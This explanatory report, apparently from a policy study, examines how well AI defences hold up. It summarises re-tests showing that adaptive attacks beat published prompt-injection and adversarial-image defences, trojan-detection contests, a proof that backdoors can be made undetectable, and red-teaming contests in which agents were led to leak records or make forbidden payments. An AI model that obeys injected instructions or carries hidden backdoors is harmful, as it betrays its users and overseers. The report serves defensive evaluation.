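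Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language-model defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed list of injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Another defence, RPO, adds an optimised instruction to stop jailbreaks. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

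| Study | Defences | Earlier result | Result of re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 9, for images | Accepted for publication as robust | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13, mostly for images | Nearly all had undergone adaptive tests by their designers | All 13 less accurate than claimed |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12, for language models | Attack success near zero for most | Attack success above 90% for most |

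At least one of the 34 defences came from a government laboratory. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory designed the defence based on error-correcting codes, one of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues beat. None of the 34 appears to have come from a prize contest like the Army's.

#### Why the original tests missed the problems

Many designers tested their defence with an attack that had beaten somebody else's, without adapting it to their own. Others gave the attack program the wrong goal. For example, a defence might combine a classifier with an alarm for strange images. An attack designed only to fool the classifier will often set off the alarm, but this doesn't show that the alarm would catch an image designed to fool both.

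Complexity also gave designers false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues often found that a complicated defence depended on one or two components, and that defeating those was enough to break it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers tried. Several designers combined their method with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger. In many cases it was weaker than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak to make the model much more robust.

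Language-model researchers have often tested defences with lists of old prompts. A defence can learn to block everything on such a list and still fail when an attacker rewords the request. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both direct the model back to the user's task, which helps little if an injected instruction is presented as a necessary step in that task.

A defence can also fail without an adaptive attacker. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD, which finds patches and blacks them out, and NAPGuard, which marks their location. Both worked well on the image collection they were trained on. On higher-resolution street scenes, PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings instead. One measure of NAPGuard's accuracy fell by 50% and a stricter one by 80%. An army that moved such a defence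 from street cameras to drones could have the same problem.

#### How representative the studies are

Across the three studies, researchers beat 32 of 34 defences at least partly, but this isn't the failure rate of defences in general, because they chose which ones to attack. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) cut another published defence's accuracy to 0%. The paper's author acknowledges picking AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure", though a leading security conference had accepted it. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on every one they had chosen, so their results are harder to dismiss as cherry-picking.

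Both exceptions in the 2018 study used adversarial training, which makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't prevent them all. In its later call for proposals, DARPA gave a version of this method as an example of an existing defence that GARD's teams should beat.

Newer defences may be better. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports that its defence against prompt injection cut the success rate of attacks on an AI agent from 89% to under 4%. The agent completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the defence. With PiGuard, a rival defence, about 6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 55% of ordinary tasks. The attacker in this test could read the conversation and tailor its instructions to it, which is stronger than using a fixed list of prompts but not the same as adapting to the defence. CausalArmor's own developers ran the test.

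### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular answer. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the winning answer gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other answer gets at most $p_B$, the limit is

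$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and "truck" gets 90% of the votes while "car" gets 10%. The positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The table gives the worst possible vote shares for changes of different sizes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, where each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1.

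| Size of change | Lowest possible share for "truck" | Highest possible share for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

The noise limits the damage. If an attacker makes a small change to the image, most noisy copies of the altered image could also have been noisy copies of the original. Because the two collections are so similar, the classifier's vote can shift only gradually. The proof covers every change of a given size, including the one that an attacker with full knowledge of the system would choose, so an adaptive attack can't beat the guarantee unless the defender has made an error in the proof or the software.

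#### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit of 0.64 is tiny compared with the change a patch can make. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73. An adversarial patch on a truck may alter hundreds of pixels. Smoothing may stop some patches, but the proof does not guarantee this.

The defender can increase the limit by adding more noise, but the classifier then makes more mistakes, which lowers $p_A$ and may cancel the gain. The method also takes a lot of computation because the defender has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 100 noisy copies "truck", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is at least 93%, which gives a limit of 0.75. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the limit rises to 1.9. A drone that has to process several frames a second could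 not easily run its classifier 100,000 times on each frame.

The guarantee also does not mean that the original answer was right. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a truck for a car, it will make the same mistake on every altered version of that image within the limit.

#### Guarantees against patches

Other methods assume that the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. In a simplified version, a model classifies 100 small windows of an image separately, and the most common result becomes its answer. Suppose it classifies 70 windows as "truck" and 30 as "no truck", and a patch of the permitted size can overlap at most 12 windows. However skilled the attacker is, the patch can't affect the other 88 windows, so "truck" still wins by at least 58 to 42.

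*DetectorGuard* (2021) applies a similar idea to patches that hide objects from a detector. It uses a classifier with this kind of protection to check each part of the image for signs of an object. If the classifier finds an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. For objects that meet the proof's conditions, a patch within the size limit can't hide the object without setting off the alarm.

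This is closer to what an army needs, but the proof doesn't cover patches above the permitted size, or an attack that makes a tank look like a school bus without hiding it. Someone also has to respond to the alarm. The classifier may be less accurate on ordinary images, because small windows contain less context than a whole picture.

GARD didn't pay for the 2019 smoothing proof, which came out before the programme's planned start. It is unclear whether GARD supported DetectorGuard, which is not on the list of public resources in DARPA's *GARD*. The programme asked its theory teams for mathematical limits on how much damage an attack could do. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, said he didn't expect any single defence to be "perfect forever" and that practice was still ahead of theory. He said cryptographers can tell how much security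 a longer key provides, but AI researchers had no equivalent.

### Trojans designed to evade detection

TrojAI's hidden tests included few trojans designed to escape its detectors. An academic contest in 2022 tested such trojans directly. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the prizes.

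In one track, entrants attacked the detectors. Each team received clean networks that recognised handwritten digits, along with specifications for 200 trojans. It had to submit 200 trojaned networks whose triggers worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers' server then used three detectors to try to tell these from clean networks. The best detector had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary trojans and 0.74 on a harder kind that the organisers had developed. On the three winning entries, it scored between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

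A flaw in the scoring made these results look somewhat better than they were. Teams had an incentive to push a detector's AUC below 0.5, but a defender can turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7 by reversing the detector's answers. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning trojans still beat the organisers' harder trojans after allowing for this. The winning trojans also reduced a detector called MNTD to chance, even though the server had trained it on the submitted trojans.

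The organisers then used one of the top three methods to produce new trojaned networks and challenged the detection teams to find them.

| Detector | AUC on the evasive trojans |
|---|---|
| ABS | 0.49 |
| MNTD | 0.50 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 |
| Exness team | 0.997 |
| IUB team | 1.00 |
| Di Tang | 1.00 |

New detectors therefore found trojans that existing ones had missed almost entirely. The IUB and Exness teams analysed the networks' weights. Exness had won the contest's ordinary detection track with a simple method that summarised the weights in each layer, much as some TrojAI teams did. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving traces in the weights, which would help defenders.

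The defenders probably won here largely because they went last, as the attackers did in the re-tests of published defences, which the attackers usually won. An agency checking a supplier's model might not get to go last, because an attacker can test a trojan against every public detector before delivery. The agency could develop a new detector later, but it would first have to suspect a new kind of trojan and probably collect examples of it. These networks were also small and did a very simple task.

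#### A proof that some trojans are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better detectors can't solve the whole problem if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They gave two main constructions, which differ in what the inspector can see.

The construction for an inspector who can only run the model uses a trigger that works like a digital signature. The attacker holds a secret key and can activate the trojan by slightly altering any input so that it carries a valid signature. An inspector without the key could try billions of inputs and almost certainly never produce a valid signature. But someone who can read the model's weights and structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

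The other construction hides the trojan even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, in which the earlier weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker instead chooses earlier weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random weights would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no practical program can solve.

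The proof doesn't contradict the perfect scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Those teams looked for trojans planted by retraining ordinary networks, which left traces. The proof shows that a sufficiently sophisticated attacker can avoid leaving usable traces in certain models. It doesn't show that anyone has done this in a modern vehicle detector or language model, and it doesn't rule out defences that don't depend on detection. An agency could do its own training with random numbers it trusts, or alter inputs to disrupt the trigger.

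The proof also matters for certified defences, because a model can appear robust in every test an inspector has the resources to run and still have a trojan that affects nearly any input. A supplier's certificate is useful only if the buyer can verify it for the actual model and input.

### How far this applies to contest winners

The strongest reason to expect similar failures among defences from competitions is that they have weaker public evidence behind them than the academic defences that failed. The designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had published their methods, shared their code and usually tried adaptive attacks. The six xTechScalable AI entries described as protecting against attacks have no published attack success rates.

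But the comparison covers only some of the products, because the re-tests concern defences that try to make a model respond correctly to malicious inputs. We can learn little from them about tools that check labels or list a model's components. The contest entries that scan finished models are more like the detectors in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge. None of these studies examined privacy products such as Protopia AI's.

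Many attacks would also be less successful in the field than in the studies. Tramèr and colleagues had the full model and could alter images digitally, while an enemy may have to guess which detector a drone uses and print a patch that works in rain. But it is risky to assume that an enemy lacks the model when it can capture the equipment, and model extraction can provide a substitute even when it can't. A company can also update its product after a successful attack, whereas a published defence usually stays unchanged. For this reason, Draper hoped that ART would help developers distribute new defences quickly.

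#### Raising the attacker's costs

A defender could argue that a defence can be worth buying even if, like locks and armour, it doesn't stop every attacker. The success rates Nasr and colleagues report don't refute this, because they deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. They do say that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours.

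Whether the extra cost matters depends on how often the attacker has to pay it. Suppose a defence forces an enemy to spend $5,000 on computing to design a patch that works. If the enemy prints it for 1,000 trucks, the added cost is $5 per truck, which is unlikely to deter anyone. If the army uses ten detectors that each require a different patch, the enemy has to spend $50,000 and also find out which detector is overhead. Using ten detectors might therefore be worthwhile even though every patch eventually works.

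The number of queries an attack requires can matter more than money. One well-known automated attack on language models takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens. An online service could notice that much activity from one user. But an enemy with a copy of the model can make the same queries in private, and the defence would only make it use some computing time.

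The burden a defence places on its user also matters. The baseline defence in Armory's tracking test reduced performance with and without an attack, so it would have been a bad purchase even if it had made attacks harder. Firms that claim to make attacks harder should therefore show how many hours, queries and dollars a skilled team needs to beat the product, compared with an unprotected model, and how much ordinary performance the user loses. In its call for GARD, DARPA proposed recording several of these measures, including the number of queries, the attacker's access to the model and the computation the defence requires.

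## Public red-teaming contests and field tests of government AI

Academics who re-test defences choose their own targets. Since 2024, defence and security agencies have also organised attacks on AI, either by inviting crowds to look for weaknesses or by hiring a red team to attack the AI in military vehicles.

### Chatbots for military medicine

In autumn 2024, CDAO and the Pentagon's health officials asked medical staff to look for faults in three popular language models. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise as part of CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. Participants tested two possible uses of the models, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare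 analysts, produced over 800 findings.

Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's description of these findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases". A bias can harm patients without any attacker, for example if a model leaves chest pain out of women's summaries more often than men's. An attacker could exploit a vulnerability through prompt injection, for example by hiding a sentence in a referral letter that makes the model omit an allergy. The published total combines the two, so readers can't tell how many findings involve an attack. The public accounts also don't compare the three models' results.

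Clinicians are more likely than security researchers to notice that a summary is dangerous. But most of them presumably have little practice at attacking AI, so the exercise was probably better at finding medical errors than at showing what a skilled enemy could do.

A health official said the findings would help shape policy, and the Pentagon planned to turn them into test data for judging future products. Neither use involves fixing one of the three models and having the same people attack it again, and no such re-test appears to be public.

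CDAO had already begun running AI bias bounties in early 2024, offering money to people who could show that a chatbot gave biased answers. The Pentagon's announcement of the medical results, reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions a "valuable" exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, probably one of these, but doesn't report the findings. Such contests can uncover unfair treatment that an agency's own staff have missed, but they are weak evidence about security, because a chatbot could treat everyone equally and still obey an instruction planted by an enemy.

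### Competitions to attack AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, backed a much larger contest in 2025 with the security firm Gray Swan AI. The contest was civilian and used commercial models, which the organisers had set up as agents that could use tools and handle private data. Members of the public tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by disclosing someone's records or making a forbidden payment.

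*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempted attacks against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. Each attempt takes little effort, so an attacker can make many. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 29% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 97% of the time.

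Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. But the researchers' own tests gave similar results, with nearly all the agents breaking their rules in most of the tasks within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to beat. Gray Swan sells AI security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the contest recorded thousands of successful attacks, which are hard to dismiss as a few lucky tricks.

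A successor contest focused on indirect prompt injection against agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compiled 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark covering 41 kinds of forbidden behaviour. The researchers took at most nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. Some combinations had no successful attacks, so at least some models resisted everything the crowd tried on a particular task.

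The organisers published their testing software but withheld most of the attacks, releasing only some that worked on models with public weights. They gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full data.

A company can use this data to change its model and then rerun the old attacks. If far fewer succeed, the company may have fixed the weakness or only taught the model to recognise those particular attacks. Finding out which would require new attackers who know about the change. Both contests compared models, but neither measured a defence before and after an improvement.

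### Why a count of findings doesn't measure security

The medical exercise produced about four findings per participant. Twice as many participants, or another week, would probably have produced more findings, even though the models would have been no less safe. The total also depends on whether the organisers merge near-identical reports, and a clumsy phrase and a leak of every patient's records each count as one finding.

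Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their usual solution shows what is missing from the total. Suppose two groups test the same model separately. The first finds $n_1$ flaws, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of the flaws are on both lists. If all flaws are equally easy to find, an estimate of the total number is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The table applies this to two imaginary models.

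| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by the first group | 60 | 60 |
| Flaws found by the second group | 50 | 50 |
| Flaws found by both | 30 | 5 |
| Different flaws found | 80 | 105 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 600 |
| Estimated flaws still unknown | 20 | 495 |

Model B seems to have many more undiscovered flaws than model A, although the number of different flaws found was fairly similar, with 80 in model A and 105 in model B. The two groups kept finding the same problems in model A, which suggests that few remain, but their findings in model B hardly overlapped. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which increases the overlap and makes the estimates too low, so the estimates of 20 remaining flaws in model A and 495 in model B are closer to minimums.

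An organiser could do this calculation from a crowd contest's records by randomly splitting the participants into two groups. None of the published accounts of the medical exercise gives the overlap. Models would also be easier to compare if organisers gave the same attackers equal time on each and reported how long they took to get a first success. A count of successes from an open contest partly reflects which model participants found most interesting or rewarding to attack.

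### SABER: attacking vehicles and drones in the field

Members of the public can't readily attack a military drone, so DARPA started a programme in 2025 to test such systems, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's workings, so nobody could tell how well those attacks would work in a real operation. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already in use on the battlefield. The programme's web page, *SABER*, describes the resulting risks as largely unknown.

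#### What the red team may attack

Bastian argued in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. A military system also has sensors, data links and stored training data, and an enemy can interfere with any of them. In a briefing for possible bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identified eight points of attack.

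| Where the red team attacks | What it tries to do |
|---|---|
| Surroundings while the system collects data | Arrange scenes that will poison the training data |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| Link from the sensors to storage | Corrupt the data on its way |
| Database | Break in and poison the stored data |
| Model | Alter it directly |
| Data reaching the model in use | Degrade it |
| Model in use | Query it to copy it or reconstruct its training data |
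| Surroundings during a mission | Place a trojan's trigger or an adversarial patch |

SABER's red team can use hacking and electronic warfare (interference with radio, radar and other signals) as well as printed patches, but only to make the AI fail. Breaking into a camera to corrupt the images a vehicle's AI receives would count, but jamming that only cuts a drone's radio link would not. SABER also excludes large language models and concentrates on the smaller models that recognise objects and help machines steer.

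Companies develop the attacks, and one of them combines the attacks into a toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit against systems supplied by separate "blue teams", which also help to run the experiments.

#### The two exercises

In the first exercise, a driverless ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal. The red team tries to reduce its average speed by confusing its perception of the ground ahead. The vehicle carries several kinds of sensor, including cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser, so a patch that fools only the cameras might have little effect.

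In the second exercise, the target is a small helicopter-like drone that uses AI to finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after an enemy jams its link to the operator. The red team tries to make the mission fail.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week. The red team gets different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. This could show how much protection an army gets from keeping its models secret, which the laboratory re-tests left open. For example, if a patch designed with full knowledge halves the vehicle's speed and one designed without it has no effect, secrecy provides substantial protection, at least until the enemy captures a vehicle and can study its models.

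DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. A blue team could fix a weakness between two experiments and let the red team try again, though DARPA doesn't promise this. It also doesn't guarantee that a blue team will retrain its model on data the red team has poisoned, and the red team can't plant a trojan that way unless the model is retrained. DARPA says only that it will test poisoned data pipelines in some form.

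#### How DARPA scores the attackers

Bastian's briefing defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights $\theta$ sum to 1. DARPA wants $R$ to rise by 20% between the first experiment and the third, and hopes for 40% by the fourth.

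In an invented example, a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and slows to 10 km/h under attack, so $P$ is 0.5. With $T$ at 0.4, $C$ at 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $R$ is 2.35. If the red team later achieves the same slowdown in half the time and at half the cost, $R$ rises by 26% to 2.96. That is enough to meet the target for the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower than before. $R$ reasonably measures progress in attacking, but a rise in $R$ doesn't mean that the vehicle has become less secure, and values of $R$ aren't comparable between programmes that chose different weights.

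The formula also needs care in the second exercise, which uses drones. The briefing lists the mission failure rate as the numerator of $P$, which, taken literally, would lower the red team's score whenever it made more missions fail. The mission success rate under attack would work as the numerator, and it fits the briefing's definition of $P$ better.

#### Where the programme stands

DARPA expected to begin in November 2025, but the public contracts came later. In February 2026, it awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). It also awarded Lockheed Martin up to $4.7 million that month, according to the contract database HigherGov. Kitware (2026), a software firm, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The three contracts total at most $12.6 million.

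Under DARPA's rules, BAE Systems and Kitware are mainly building attacks on military AI, though Kitware's announcement and the headline about BAE Systems both describe the work as protecting it. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks, such as adversarial patches, and will take part in field tests.

SABER has a 24-month schedule that starts with four months of preparation. If the schedule began in February 2026, the first experiment with the ground vehicle would have taken place around mid-2026, and the drone exercise would begin in spring 2027. No results appear to be public, and many may never be released, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish.

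### What each kind of test can show

A crowd contest is good at producing attacks that its organisers would not have thought of, and can do so very cheaply when the target is a chatbot. The organisers must be willing to expose the target to strangers, which rules out most weapons. Participants also see only the part of the system the organisers put online. They could discover that a planted sentence makes an agent ignore a report, but could not tell whether the officer using the agent would notice.

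Laboratory tests are better for measurement than field tests because evaluators can control the conditions. They can place the same adversarial patch on 10,000 images of trucks, vary its size and brightness, and compare the results with and without a defence. Similarly, NIST could run every TrojAI detector on identical models. The results are precise for those images or models but may be badly wrong for a muddy truck seen from a moving drone.

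Field tests include real conditions such as mud, other sensors that may correct a camera's mistake, and people who may notice something odd. An attack that works in one is therefore a real problem for the system's owner. But field tests are expensive, so there are few of them, which makes it hard to rule out luck. Suppose a drone completes nine of ten missions normally and six of ten under attack. If the attack had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. Ten more failed attacks would not prove the system secure either.

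It would make sense to use the three methods in sequence where possible. A crowd or a specialist team would look for possible attacks, a laboratory would measure which ones work and how often, and a few field trials would test the most serious ones. For a sonar classifier or a drone's detector, people with security clearances would have to replace the crowd. There seems to be no public example of a government taking a defence through all three steps, changing it and then repeating them.

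### What the law requires

No publicly available US law clearly requires the Pentagon to have independent attackers test the AI it buys. The closest is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act that became law on 18 December 2025. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and tampering, and set standards for testing and auditing systems so that they resist manipulation. The section doesn't name evasion patches, though its list of threats isn't exhaustive. It also doesn't specify who should do the testing, how much the testers should know or what result would count as a pass.

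The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on its current practices and their gaps. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers data poisoning and adversarial tampering, and then to change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The strictest requirements should apply to the most capable systems. The framework could include attacks by an outside team, but a checklist of good practices would also satisfy the text. The Pentagon has to weigh the framework's benefits against the risk of slowing AI down. Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update but no deadline for finishing the framework.

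A third provision, section 1533, requires a team led by the head of CDAO to write a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, and requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The standard must include testing procedures and security requirements. However, a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year inside the department, and systems still in research or testing don't count. The requirement would therefore cover a widely used logistics chatbot but might not cover a targeting model used by 60 specialists, which an enemy would have much more reason to attack.

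Basumallik and colleagues also doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight when it conflicts with speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum ordered reviews of purchasing rules so that agencies could adopt the newest models quickly. The reviews were due within 120 days, long before the assessment standard.

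The intelligence agencies have separate duties. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes section 6602 as directing agency heads to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and trustworthiness, and section 6603 as calling for testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT. Neither description mentions adversarial attacks. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing a system's security and robustness throughout its life but leave the method and the choice of tester to NATO and national procedures.

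An agency can require more adversarial testing without a new law. The office behind Project Linchpin, for instance, could require in its contracts that an outside team attack the systems. Congress may also make it easier to learn from failures, since the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon.
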